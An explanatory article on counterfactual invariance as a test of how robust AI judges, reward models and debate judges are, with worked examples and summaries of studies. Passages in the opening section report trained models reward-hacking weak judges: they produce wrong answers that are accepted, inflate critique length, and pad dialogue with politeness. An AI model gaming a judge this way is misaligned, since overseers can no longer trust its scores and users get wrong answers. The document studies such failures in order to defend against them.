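# Counterfactual invariance and counterfactually augmented data as tests of a judge's robustness

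## Judges, presentation and counterfactual reasoning

A judge of texts is counterfactually invariant if its verdict never changes when a feature that ought not to matter, such as tone, is changed and everything else stays the same. Counterfactually augmented data is training data to which people or language models have added minimally edited versions of the examples, each with the label that fits it. Both ideas come from causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if something changed, rather than what tends to occur together. Researchers first developed them for text classifiers, such as detectors of toxic comments, and since 2024 have also applied them to AI systems that grade other AI systems.

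### What judges do

A judge is a person or a model, now usually a language model, that scores a text or picks the better of two. Some judges mark a single answer right or wrong, and others choose between two answers to the same question. Judging a debate is harder. In AI safety via debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human or a weaker model decides which is correct. The hope is that a judge who could not have found the answer alone can still tell which case holds up better under criticism. There is some evidence that this works with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and the human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Weaker language models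 acting as judges mostly did not improve comparably.

A reward model is a judge that gives each response a numerical score, which developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs. Most reward models are based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j is P(i > j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the responses' scores and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

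Suppose that two arguments are equally good and that confident wording earns one of them an extra half point. That argument then wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. This bias might be tolerable in a judge that only graded finished work, but developers also use verdicts to train the models whose answers the judge reads. Reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well more likely, including wording that sounds right, which is much easier to produce than a correct answer.

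Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When the model worked without an opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell, because it was producing wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic that argued against each solution delayed the problem for much longer, but only once the researchers capped the length of the critiques. In early runs without a cap, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every prompt because the judge was biased towards long text.

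Models also learn to exploit judges outside mathematics. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained against a small Qwen judge drifted into implausibly long monologues, repeated affirmations and excessive politeness. Adding a reward term for length only led to other exploits. The same exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, so a better judge helps, but nobody had yet trained a model against it.

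The bias often starts in the data. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the winning responses in a preference dataset are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens, the word pieces that language models read.

### One debate, judged twice

Suppose two sides debate which mountain's summit lies farthest from the centre of the Earth. Side A argues for Chimborazo in Ecuador, which is correct, because the Earth bulges at the equator. Side B argues for Everest and ends with "No summit stands higher above sea level, so Everest is probably the answer." A judge reads the transcript and picks a side. An editor then changes "probably" to "beyond question", makes the rest of side B's argument sound equally certain, and changes nothing else. The judge reads the new transcript with no memory of the first. If the verdict changes from Chimborazo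 to Everest, the new wording caused the change.

Tone is a presentation attribute here, meaning a feature of how a text is written that the analyst thinks should not affect the verdict. That judgment depends on the setting. In ordinary life, a confident witness may well be a better witness. But a developer can easily make a debater sound sure of either answer, and once training rewards a confident tone, tone will no longer be evidence of the truth.

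Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran something close to this experiment with 369 human judges, each of whom judged one debate. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions, then rewrote the argument and rebuttal of one side only. Each rewrite used one of four styles: more jargon, greater length, logical fallacies, or placing earlier information where it would anchor the reader. The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of the rewritten debates and an innocent suspect in the other half, which separates the effect of the rewriting from the effect of arguing for the truth. Pooled over the four styles, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single style had a statistically significant effect on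 its own.

That is decent evidence that people are not invariant, but the 8.6 points do not estimate the effect of a typical rewording, because the team kept a rewrite only if it had shifted at least one of six language models towards the rewritten side and none away from it. Some rewrites also changed more than the presentation. The long version added a supporting reason, and a fallacy is a fault in the argument itself, so a judge who reacted to either was not necessarily reacting to style.

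### Association and intervention

Someone who wants to know whether a judge rewards confidence might start with records of past debates, say 1,000 of them on many different questions. Side B had strong material in 500 of these debates and weak material in the other 500. It wrote confidently in 400 of the debates with strong material but in only 100 of those with weak material. The judge in this example ignored tone and gave side B the win in 70% of the debates where its material was strong and 30% of those where it was weak.

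In the records, side B then wins 310 of its 500 confident debates (62%) and 190 of its 500 plain ones (38%). This 24-point gap is an association between confidence and winning, and it appears even though the judge pays no attention to tone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give the same warning about reward models in *RATE*. If the negative responses in a test set also tend to have more typos, comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses measures typos along with sentiment. The comparison can then appear to show a large effect of sentiment on a reward model that is completely insensitive to it.

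Intervening instead means making side B confident in every one of the same 1,000 debates and observing how the judge decides. In this example, side B still wins 500.

In the notation of causal inference, Z is the attribute, X is the text, and X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else were unchanged. X(plain) and X(confident) are two versions of one transcript, which statisticians call potential outcomes. If f is the judge and f(X) is its score for side B, the effect of tone on the score in one debate is f(X(confident)) − f(X(plain)), and the average of that difference over many debates is the average treatment effect. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, illustrate X(z) with clinical notes, where X(z) is the note that would have existed if the patient, with the same diagnosis, had gone to a hospital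 with a different house style.

Records never contain both the actual and the counterfactual version of a case, which is the fundamental problem of causal inference. The problem is severe in medicine, because nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it. It is less severe for text, because an editor can write the missing version, or something close to it, and the judge can evaluate both.

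What "all else left alone" means takes some care. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, set out the standard account, due to Judea Pearl. A causal model has an equation for each variable, which computes it from its causes and from unobserved background factors. Intervening on a variable means striking out its equation and writing in a fixed value. To find a counterfactual one works in order:

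1. Infer the background factors from what actually happened. In the debate these would include the evidence side B had and the points it chose to make.
2. Set the attribute to its new value, here a confident tone.
3. Run the remaining equations forward with the same background factors and see what text comes out.

In the last step, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues chose to keep side A's turns word for word, though side A might have answered differently if side B had really been more confident in its opening argument. Their figure therefore measures the wording's effect on the judge and leaves out any effect it would have had on the opponent. Keeping the turns fixed seems right for auditing a judge.

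### Causal graphs, confounding and selection

A causal graph draws such a model as variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. For the debates in the records:

- material → side B's evidence → transcript → verdict
- material → side B's tone → transcript

Feder and colleagues describe a convention in which an arrow in a causal graph allows for a direct effect and a missing arrow rules one out, so the missing arrows are the strong claims. This graph has no arrow directly from material to verdict, which amounts to claiming that the judge knows about side B's material only through the transcript.

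Tone and verdict can be correlated in this graph for two reasons. Tone may affect the verdict through the transcript, which is the effect the auditor is looking for. Or the material may affect both. This is confounding, in which a shared cause makes two variables move together even if neither affects the other. Confounding produced the entire 24-point gap. Assigning the tone by coin flip would remove the arrow from material to tone, and the gap with it. Editing also removes the confounding, because both versions of a debate share the same material.

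Selection determines which cases enter the data, and it can create an association between features that are unrelated across all cases. Suppose that over all debates tone and outcome are unrelated, with side B confident half the time and winning half the time. A website archives the debates but drops the ones in which side B was plain and lost, because nobody reads them. In the archive, side B still wins half the debates in which it was confident, but it wins all the debates in which it was plain. A judge trained on that archive will learn to mark confidence down.

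Confounding and selection both harm a judge through the labels it learns from. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with product and film reviews. In the confounding example, people who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing and may also get more "helpful" votes, so cheerfulness predicts helpfulness without causing it. In the selection example, a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, so genre predicts the rating. A model trained on either dataset can score well by relying on the wrong feature.

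More data of the same kind does not necessarily fix this. The RRM paper of 2024 analyzes the extreme case in which quality and a superficial artifact are perfectly correlated. Raters who respond to the artifact then produce the same preference data as raters who respond only to quality, so no amount of that data can show which they are doing. In the debate case, if every strong argument on record is also a confident one, someone has to write a strong argument in a plain tone, or a weak one in a confident tone, to find out what the judge responds to.

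### Two ideas and where they came from

A judge is counterfactually invariant to tone if f(X(plain)) = f(X(confident)), and likewise for any other pair of tones. This criterion applies to each individual case, but it does not require the verdict to be correct, so a judge who always sides with the first speaker meets it. Kusner and colleagues remark that their own version of the criterion does not address how good a predictor is.

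The second idea is to test and train judges on edited examples. A label-preserving edit changes only presentation, so the correct verdict stays the same, as with the confident rewrite of side B. A label-flipping edit is the smallest change of substance that makes a different verdict correct. In the mountain debate, changing "farthest from the centre of the Earth" in the question to "highest above sea level" makes Everest the right answer. The judge who favours the first speaker fails this test because their verdict does not change with the question. To test a judge, one runs it on the original and edited versions and checks that the verdict changes after label-flipping edits and stays the same after label-preserving ones. To train a judge, one adds the edited texts with their correct labels to the training data, so that tone no longer predicts who wins.

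The criterion began in work on discrimination. In 2017 Kusner and colleagues called a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In one of their examples, an insurer charges more for red cars. If people of one race prefer red cars but have no more accidents than anyone else, the price depends on race even though the formula doesn't include it.

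Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied this to text by swapping words that name groups. Their baseline toxicity detector rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. They used the swapped sentences to measure the problem and to train models to avoid it. They also noticed that some swaps should change the verdict, since "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not.

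Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced training data edited to flip labels in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to revise film reviews until the opposite label fitted. One neural classifier trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on the revised versions, not much better than guessing. Two years later, Veitch and colleagues gave a general definition of counterfactual invariance, covering any attribute that an analyst thinks should not matter, and showed that the right way to train for it depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

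Researchers extended this work to AI judges in 2024. That year, RRM drew a causal graph of preference labels and built extra training pairs from it, and RATE used rewritten responses to estimate what a reward model responds to. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges the same answers with and without phrases such as "I'm not sure" and found that verdicts changed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the 2021 definition to reward models almost unchanged, treating the prompt and response together as the text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trained reward models on pairs that differ mainly in one attribute that should count, and on pairs labelled as ties to teach them to ignore the rest.

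Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, have since applied the criterion to the model that writes the answers, asking that the quality of its advice not depend on a user's race or gender where these are irrelevant. They measured quality with a reward model, which gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male user. Their preferred method therefore takes the answers to both versions of a prompt, changes the demographic words in them to match one version, and scores them all against that version.

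## Defining what a verdict must not depend on

For any attribute Z, the definition of counterfactual invariance by Veitch and colleagues reads

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost everywhere, for all values z and z′ of Z.

"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions only among cases that together have probability zero. A judge swayed by tone in one debate out of a thousand therefore fails. This standard is very strict, so auditors usually report how often a judge breaks the equation rather than whether it ever does.

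### Scores, choices and cut-offs

The output f(X) can be a score, a choice between two texts, or a verdict reached by comparing a score with a threshold, and the equation is stricter for some of these than for others. Suppose a judge gives side B of the mountain debate 0.62 when side B writes plainly and 0.71 when it writes confidently. The score is not invariant, but the verdict is the same both times if the threshold is 0.5. If the threshold is 0.65, the verdict changes. The verdict is invariant at every threshold only if the score is invariant.

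Simply moving the threshold to where few scores lie can therefore make a judge look more invariant. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* by asking each judge for a graded score, applying the thresholds themselves, and comparing judges at similar levels of invariance.

Choices between two responses can be invariant even when the scores are not, because an equal shift in both scores cancels out. Demir and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry training does not penalize such a shift across all the answers to one prompt. A reward model could take half a point off every answer to a question from a woman and still rank those answers the same way it would for a man. Its scores would still depend on the user's gender, which becomes a problem when someone compares scores across prompts.

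Language models also sometimes give different verdicts on the same text, so f(X) is best read as the probability that the judge picks side B on that transcript. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) allow for this by running each prompt three times and subtracting the rate at which the reruns disagree from the rate at which an edit changes the verdict.

### Three parts of a text

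Veitch and colleagues work out what an invariant judge can use by dividing the text according to its causal relations to the attribute and the label. In the mountain debate, the attribute is side B's tone and the label is the verdict of a careful expert who reads the transcript.

| Part of the text | Tone affects it | It affects the label | In the mountain debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_Z^⊥ | no | possibly | side A's turns, the mountain each side names, the heights side B gives |
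| X_Y^⊥ | possibly | no | "probably" or "beyond question" |
| X_Y∧Z | yes | yes | qualifications that a confident writer leaves out |

The last row is the awkward one. Side B originally wrote "No summit stands higher above sea level, so Everest is probably the answer." A debater told to sound certain might write "No summit stands higher, so Everest is the answer beyond question." The confident version omits "above sea level", which was the best clue that side B was answering a different question from the one asked. Veitch and colleagues give a similar example from product reviews, where an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which really is more helpful. If an editor changes only the adverbs, "above sea level" stays, and this mixed part of the text is nearly empty. The division therefore depends on what "changing the tone" means.

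One sentence can contribute to all of the parts. Veitch and colleagues chose this abstract division to avoid listing every hidden property of a text, such as its topic and writing quality, and working out the causes and effects of each. The drawback is that nobody can mark where one part stops and another starts in a real transcript.

They then prove that a judge is invariant if and only if its output depends on X_Z^⊥ alone, and that this part always exists when the attribute is discrete. An invariant judge must therefore ignore both the adverbs and the mixed part, even when the mixed part would help it reach the right verdict. If tone includes the habit of dropping qualifications, a judge invariant to tone cannot credit a debater for keeping them.

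Kusner and colleagues mention less drastic, path-specific versions of their fairness criterion, which block the attribute's influence along some causal routes and permit it along others. For the debate judge, one could let tone affect the verdict through missing qualifications but not through adverbs. The analyst then has to say which route each change in the text belongs to, which requires a much more detailed causal model.

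### Every case or only the average

A judge can treat two styles equally on average and still change its verdict in every single case. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show this with two independent fair coin flips and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of the coins shows 1, a rule that logicians call exclusive or. Turned into a judge, it might work like this:

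| | Side B plain | Side B confident |
|---|---|---|
| Side B speaks first | B wins | A wins |
| Side B speaks second | A wins | B wins |

If side B speaks first in half of the debates, it wins 50% of all debates whether its tone is plain or confident. The average effect of tone is zero, even though changing the tone reverses every verdict. An auditor who compares win rates will miss this effect, even after sorting the debates by topic or strength of evidence, unless the records also show who spoke first.

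The same reasoning limits how many verdicts can depend on tone when the average win rate does not. Fawkes and Evans sort cases by how the outcome responds to the attribute. Here that gives four groups of debates: those side B wins in either style, those it loses in either style, those it wins only when confident, and those it wins only when plain. If side B's win rate is the same in both styles, the last two groups are the same size. If that rate is w, each of these two groups can make up at most min(w, 1 − w) of the debates, so the share of verdicts that flip can be anywhere from 0 to 2·min(w, 1 − w). With a win rate of 70%, up to 60% of the verdicts could depend on tone without changing the average.

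Nobody would build the exclusive-or judge, but a judge could have a milder form of the same flaw, trusting confident writing on familiar subjects and distrusting it on obscure ones. A debater in training could learn which style to use on which subjects, and so gain from tone even if tone had no effect on average. The experiment with 369 human judges described earlier could not have detected this, because each person judged only one debate. Its 8.6 percentage points are a net figure, so the share of people whose verdict depended on the rewriting may have been higher.

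Fawkes and Evans also prove that the two notions, equality of distributions and equality in every case, agree once one conditions on the outcome itself or on everything the judge reads, which fixes the outcome. The definitions of Kusner and colleagues and of Veitch and colleagues are therefore equivalent, although the first is about probabilities and the second about individual cases.

A model that writes answers rarely produces the same text twice, so it is natural to compare distributions of its answers. Demir and colleagues ask that the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone of the answers have roughly the same distribution under both versions of a prompt. Averaging over repeated runs on one prompt or transcript is harmless, but averaging over different transcripts is not.

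### The constant judge

A judge that gives the same verdict whatever it reads is perfectly invariant, and training for invariance can produce something like it. Veitch and colleagues trained a classifier on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They penalized the classifier for letting its output depend on negation words. When the penalty was too strong, the classifier returned the same label for every input.

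A judge must therefore also be sensitive to label-flipping edits, and Chen and colleagues measure invariance and sensitivity separately. S is the share of label-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same, and R is the share of label-flipping edits after which it changes. The constant judge has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. A plain average gives both of them 0.5. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of S and R is possible, so R cannot be inferred from a high S.

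Real judges can behave much like a judge that always gives the same verdict. Chen and colleagues asked seven mostly small models whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits made a claim overreach, such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" or deleting a "may", and three human annotators confirmed that each edit had that effect. Other edits changed only the format, the register or the order of clauses. With thresholds set so that every judge had an S of at least 0.90, the averages were S = 0.945 and R = 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561. All seven would have looked excellent in an audit that used only the harmless edits. Stronger models may well do better.

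Weng and colleagues built the same two-part test for judges that decide whether an AI agent has broken a safety policy. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which should not affect the verdict, and they also made it stricter or more lenient, which should shift verdicts in a predictable direction. A judge whose verdicts did not depend on the policy would pass the first part but fail the second.

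Image classifiers had this problem before AI judges did. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could alter the content that determined the class of almost any image without changing a network's internal activations. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers with a mathematical guarantee that no sufficiently small change to an image would alter their output. They made changes within that limit that altered what people saw in the picture. Defending the classifiers against small, meaningless changes had made them worse at detecting changes that mattered.

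The guarantee went wrong because it used the size of a change to determine whether the change was irrelevant. Size is no better a guide for text, where replacing "some" with "all" can reverse the correct verdict and rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it unchanged.

### When the attribute touches everything

An invariant judge may use only the part of the text that the attribute Z does not affect. Fawkes and Evans prove (Proposition 4.6) that if all variables are discrete, then in almost all causal models the only invariant functions are those that use no variable that Z influences, directly or through other variables. If Z influences everything the judge reads, the judge can be invariant only by giving every text the same verdict.

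"Almost all" has a technical meaning here. Once the causal graph is fixed, a discrete causal model amounts to a list of probabilities for the background factors. The exceptional models have zero volume in the space of all such lists, just as a line has zero area in a square. The proof is short:

1. Take a judge whose verdict depends on some variable D that Z influences. The probability that its verdict survives a change of Z is a sum of probabilities from the model's list, so "this probability equals 1" is a polynomial equation in them.
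2. A polynomial equation holds either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume.
3. This one does not hold everywhere. The verdict depends on D, so there are two values of D that give different verdicts while the other variables stay fixed. In a model where changing Z switches D between those two values and moves nothing else, the verdict changes.
4. The judge is therefore invariant only in a set of models with zero volume. There are finitely many possible judges, and their exceptional sets together still have zero volume.

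Fawkes and Evans themselves give an exception. Suppose Z either adds 2 to a number or adds nothing, and the outcome depends only on whether the number is odd or even. Z then influences the number but never the outcome.

Taken literally, the proposition would rule out every useful judge of debates, because the transcript is a variable and tone influences it. But text resembles the odd-and-even case. Replacing "probably" with "beyond question" changes the transcript and leaves the word "Everest" and all the figures unchanged, so a judge that relied only on those would be invariant to tone without being constant. Under the proposition, this is an infinitely unlikely coincidence, because in almost all conceivable models a change of tone has some chance of also changing which mountain is named. An editor with clear instructions deliberately prevents that. The proposition's "almost all" covers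 models picked without any such purpose, so it is weak evidence about edits designed to leave the substance alone.

The result is more restrictive when the attribute is broad. If side B had been a more confident debater from the beginning, it might have chosen different evidence, put it in a different order and left out most of the qualifications. A judge that was invariant to all of these changes would have little left on which to base a verdict. The proposition also explains why exact invariance is too strict a requirement even for narrow edits. If one confident rewrite in a hundred garbles a relevant figure, a judge that uses that figure cannot satisfy the equation, even though its flip rate may be very low.

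The same difficulty is common in fairness research, where a person's race or sex may have influenced nearly everything on record about them. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (2023) observes that in some examples all or most of the features descend from the protected attribute, and seeks counterfactually fair predictors that still use every feature. A simple way to attempt this for text is to have an editor write the missing version of each transcript, plain or confident, and then average the scores of the two versions. The average is the same whichever version came in, provided that rewriting a plain text as confident and then as plain again returns the original, which real rewrites seldom do exactly.

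### Choosing the attribute

The mathematics does not determine what Z should be, so Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide, for each use, whether a given dependence is spurious. Treating every word that predicts the label on its own as suspect is not a reliable substitute for this judgment. Using a toy model of restaurant reviews, Eisenstein (2022) finds in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a word can predict the label even when changing the word would not change the label, and can fail to predict it even when changing the word would.

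Suppose reviewers mostly praise pizza and mostly complain about sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review, though swapping it for "sushi" would not change how positive the sentence is. Now suppose half the positive sentences and half the negative sentences contain a negation, as in "wasn't disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment on its own, yet changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that defining spuriousness in a meaningful way requires knowledge of the subject.

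It can be hard to decide whether an edit preserves the label, because that depends on the question the judge has to answer. Chen and colleagues originally counted adding hedges as a harmless edit, then removed it from the list because a hedge changes the strength of a claim. If the judge has to decide whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, "may reduce noise" and "reduces noise" should get different verdicts. The same hedge could be irrelevant if the judge only has to say which mountain is the right answer.

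Whether a judge should ignore hedges also depends on who wrote the text. Summarizing earlier research, *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes hedging words as high-precision markers of uncertainty, though their detection varies a lot between fields. It adds that this research does not separate genuine uncertainty from performed hesitancy. As with confidence, the case for requiring a judge to ignore hedges is stronger when the writer is a debater that may have been rewarded for hedging in training.

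A citation is evidence if the judge can open the source and check it, but any debater can inflate the number of citations that the judge cannot check. Structure is sometimes only presentation, and Chen and colleagues' annotators confirmed that reordering the clauses of a sentence preserved its claim in 22 of 23 cases. In a mathematical proof, however, the order of the steps can determine whether the argument is valid. A narrower attribute than "citations" or "structure" is usually better, such as the number of citations that the judge cannot check, or the use of bullet points with the order unchanged.

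Careful people will still disagree about what a verdict must not depend on. When Chen and colleagues lengthened sentences with explanatory phrases, such as "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", one annotator thought the addition changed the strength of the claim in 32 of 46 cases, while the other two almost never thought so. Chen and colleagues dropped that kind of edit from the study. Demir and colleagues faced the same problem with race and gender, and had their prompt pairs labelled by whether the attribute was relevant to the answer.

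### Features that matter only in combination

Some features, like the negations in Eisenstein's reviews, are relevant to the label but not decisive on their own. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes them with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

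A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it makes sense to demand invariance to it. The word "not" can be necessary for a contradiction. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence often doesn't produce a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues call such features necessary but not sufficient, and argue that even an ideal reader has to rely on them. They think many of the features that researchers call spurious are of this kind.

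Requiring a model to ignore features that help determine the label makes it less accurate. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on MNLI data that they had balanced so that the label was unrelated to the feature being tested. They then removed that feature from the model's internal representations step by step. Removing information about "!!", which they had inserted artificially, made little difference to accuracy. Removing information about word overlap between the two sentences caused a large drop on the hardest group of examples, because overlap helps determine the label in combination with what the words mean.

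Confidence in a debate can work in the same way. A debater can fairly say "beyond question" after a proof but not after a guess. A judge whose job includes penalizing overclaiming therefore has to consider the tone and the evidence together, which it can't do if its verdicts are invariant to tone.

This is harder to test than invariance. Replacing a necessary feature should often change the verdict, so a flip doesn't indicate a fault. The tester has to keep the feature and change what surrounds it, which can introduce other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs that shared most or all of their words but in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. It classified 93.6% of the pairs from MNLI correctly, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built to detect reliance on word overlap. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such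 as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the errors may have come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on word overlap.

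## Matching the test to the causal structure of the labels

Ordinary records contain only one version of each text, so an auditor cannot use them to check directly whether f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)). But the verdicts of a judge that ignores tone are usually statistically independent of tone, so testing for independence can catch some judges that violate the equation. Depending on how the labels came about, this independence holds either across all records or only among records with the same label. A perfectly invariant judge can fail by a wide margin if the auditor uses the wrong test.

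### Three causal structures

Veitch and colleagues work out the right test in their Theorem 3.2. Let Y be the label, and let f(X) ⟂ Z mean that the judge's output is independent of the attribute. "Given Y" means that the independence holds separately for each value of the label. If f is counterfactually invariant to Z, the theorem guarantees the following:

| Direction | Further conditions | What must hold |
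|---|---|---|
| The label causes the text (anti-causal) | none | f(X) ⟂ Z given Y |
| The text causes the label (causal-direction) | no selection on Y and Z, though there may be confounding | f(X) ⟂ Z |
| The text causes the label (causal-direction) | no confounding of Y and Z, though there may be selection, and the association of Y and Z is purely spurious | f(X) ⟂ Z given Y |

The proof uses the earlier result that an invariant judge relies only on the part of the text that the attribute does not affect. For debates, we call this part the substance. Whenever the substance is independent of tone, so is the judge's output. Two rules are enough to tell from the causal graph when this happens. Holding the middle variable fixed removes an association that runs along a chain of arrows or comes from a shared cause. Holding a common effect of two variables fixed creates an association between them.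 For example, among debates that side B won, B probably had some other advantage when its evidence was weak.

In anti-causal data, the label affects the substance, and confounding or selection links the label to tone. Substance and tone are then related only through the label, so they are independent among texts with the same label.

Causal-direction data with confounding behave differently. Suppose one website has generous raters and a house style that favours confidence, while arguments are equally good on every website. The rating is then a common effect of substance and website. A judge that ignores tone accepts the same share of confident and plain arguments overall. But among highly rated arguments, the confident ones come disproportionately from the generous website and are weaker on average, so the judge accepts a smaller share of them.

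Selection reverses the advice. The archive described earlier dropped every debate in which side B wrote plainly and lost. Suppose a new judge ignores tone and agrees with the archived verdict 80% of the time. Side B won half of its confident debates in the archive and all of its plain ones, so the judge picks side B in 50% of the confident debates and 80% of the plain ones. Among the debates that side B won, the judge picks it 80% of the time, whichever tone it used.

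The last row of the table also requires a purely spurious association, which means that once the attribute is known, only the part of the text that the attribute does not affect helps predict the label. This requirement is meant to rule out tone affecting the label through the text, which would make the label a common effect again. If causal-direction data have both confounding and selection, the theorem provides no test.

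### Which way the arrow runs in judge data

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) gives a simple rule for finding the causal direction between a text and its label. Whichever came first is typically the cause, provided that someone produced the other in response to it. Changing the cause might then change the effect, but changing the effect would not change the cause. For example, the intention causes the text if a writer states it before writing, but the text causes the label if other people label the intention after reading the text.

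The causal direction between text and label depends on the label as well as the text. Veitch and colleagues used Amazon reviews to study both directions. Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the helpfulness label. The product category causes the text, because whether a product counts as clothing shapes what the reviewer writes.

Preference ratings are causal-direction data, because a rater reads two responses and then chooses between them. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this explicit by modeling the prompt and the two responses as a treatment, like a drug in a trial, and the rater's choice as its outcome.

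Debates with assigned sides and known answers are anti-causal if the label records whether an argument defends the truth. Carro and colleagues gave one debater a true statement and the other a false one before the debate began. Swapping the assignments would have changed the arguments, but rewriting the arguments would not have changed which statement was true. They also told the debaters to keep to a consistent line of reasoning, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have converged on the same position, leaving the assigned label with much less influence on the text.

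Whether a transcript causes its label or the label causes the transcript depends on what the label records. In the mountain debate, the text causes the label if the label is the verdict of a careful expert who reads the transcript, but the label causes the text if it records which side argues for Chimborazo. A model's own attempt at a mathematics problem is usually causal-direction data, because a checker marks the finished solution and nobody decided in advance whether it would be right.

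Style may sway raters too, so Wang and colleagues draw an arrow from spurious factors such as length directly to the preference label. Style is then a real cause of the rating, even though it is irrelevant to the truth. Without selection, the unconditional test is still the right one, but conditioning on the rating can make a good judge look biased.

Suppose there are 200 strong arguments and 200 weak ones, and half of each group are written confidently and half plainly. Raters approve 60% of the strong plain arguments and 20% of the weak plain ones, and confidence adds 20 percentage points to both figures. A judge that accepts all the strong arguments and no others accepts half of the confident arguments and half of the plain ones, so it passes the unconditional test. But among the arguments that raters approved, it accepts 80 of the 120 confident ones (67%) and 60 of the 80 plain ones (75%).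 An auditor who looked only at approved arguments would wrongly conclude that the judge was biased against confidence, because the raters' bias in favour of confidence produces this gap.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) calls this structure measurement error, because the recorded label is a distorted version of an unobserved true label. Anthis and Veitch give the example of a system that predicts reoffending from records of prosecuted crimes. They suppose that race affects which crimes the police report and prosecute, but not who commits them. The appropriate test is again f(X) ⟂ Z.

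### One judge, three tests

On debates with known answers, the unconditional test is the misleading one. Suppose that in every debate one side writes confidently and the other plainly, and that the confident side is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that the judge picks the correct side 80% of the time, whichever style that side uses. The judge then accepts the confident argument in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of debates and the plain one in 38%.

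| | Confident arguments | Plain arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are correct | 70% | 30% |
| Share that the judge accepts | 62% | 38% |
| Share of correct ones that it accepts | 80% | 80% |
| Share of wrong ones that it accepts | 20% | 20% |
| Share of accepted ones that are correct | 90% | 63% |

This judge never uses tone, yet it fails the unconditional test by 24 points. It passes the test that conditions on the truth, with a gap of zero. Invariant judges with other accuracies can fail the unconditional test too. On these debates, an invariant judge with accuracy a in both styles accepts the confident side at a rate of 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a. Passing the unconditional test requires a rate of one half, so the judge passes only if a = 0.5, which is chance accuracy.

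A developer who insisted on equal acceptance rates anyway could achieve them by overruling the judge at random in about a fifth of the debates it awards to the confident side. This would lower that side's acceptance rate from 62% to 50%, but it would also lower the judge's accuracy from 80% to 70%. The judge would then accept 65% of correct arguments when they are confident and 84% when they are plain, so enforcing the wrong independence would make an invariant judge depend on tone.

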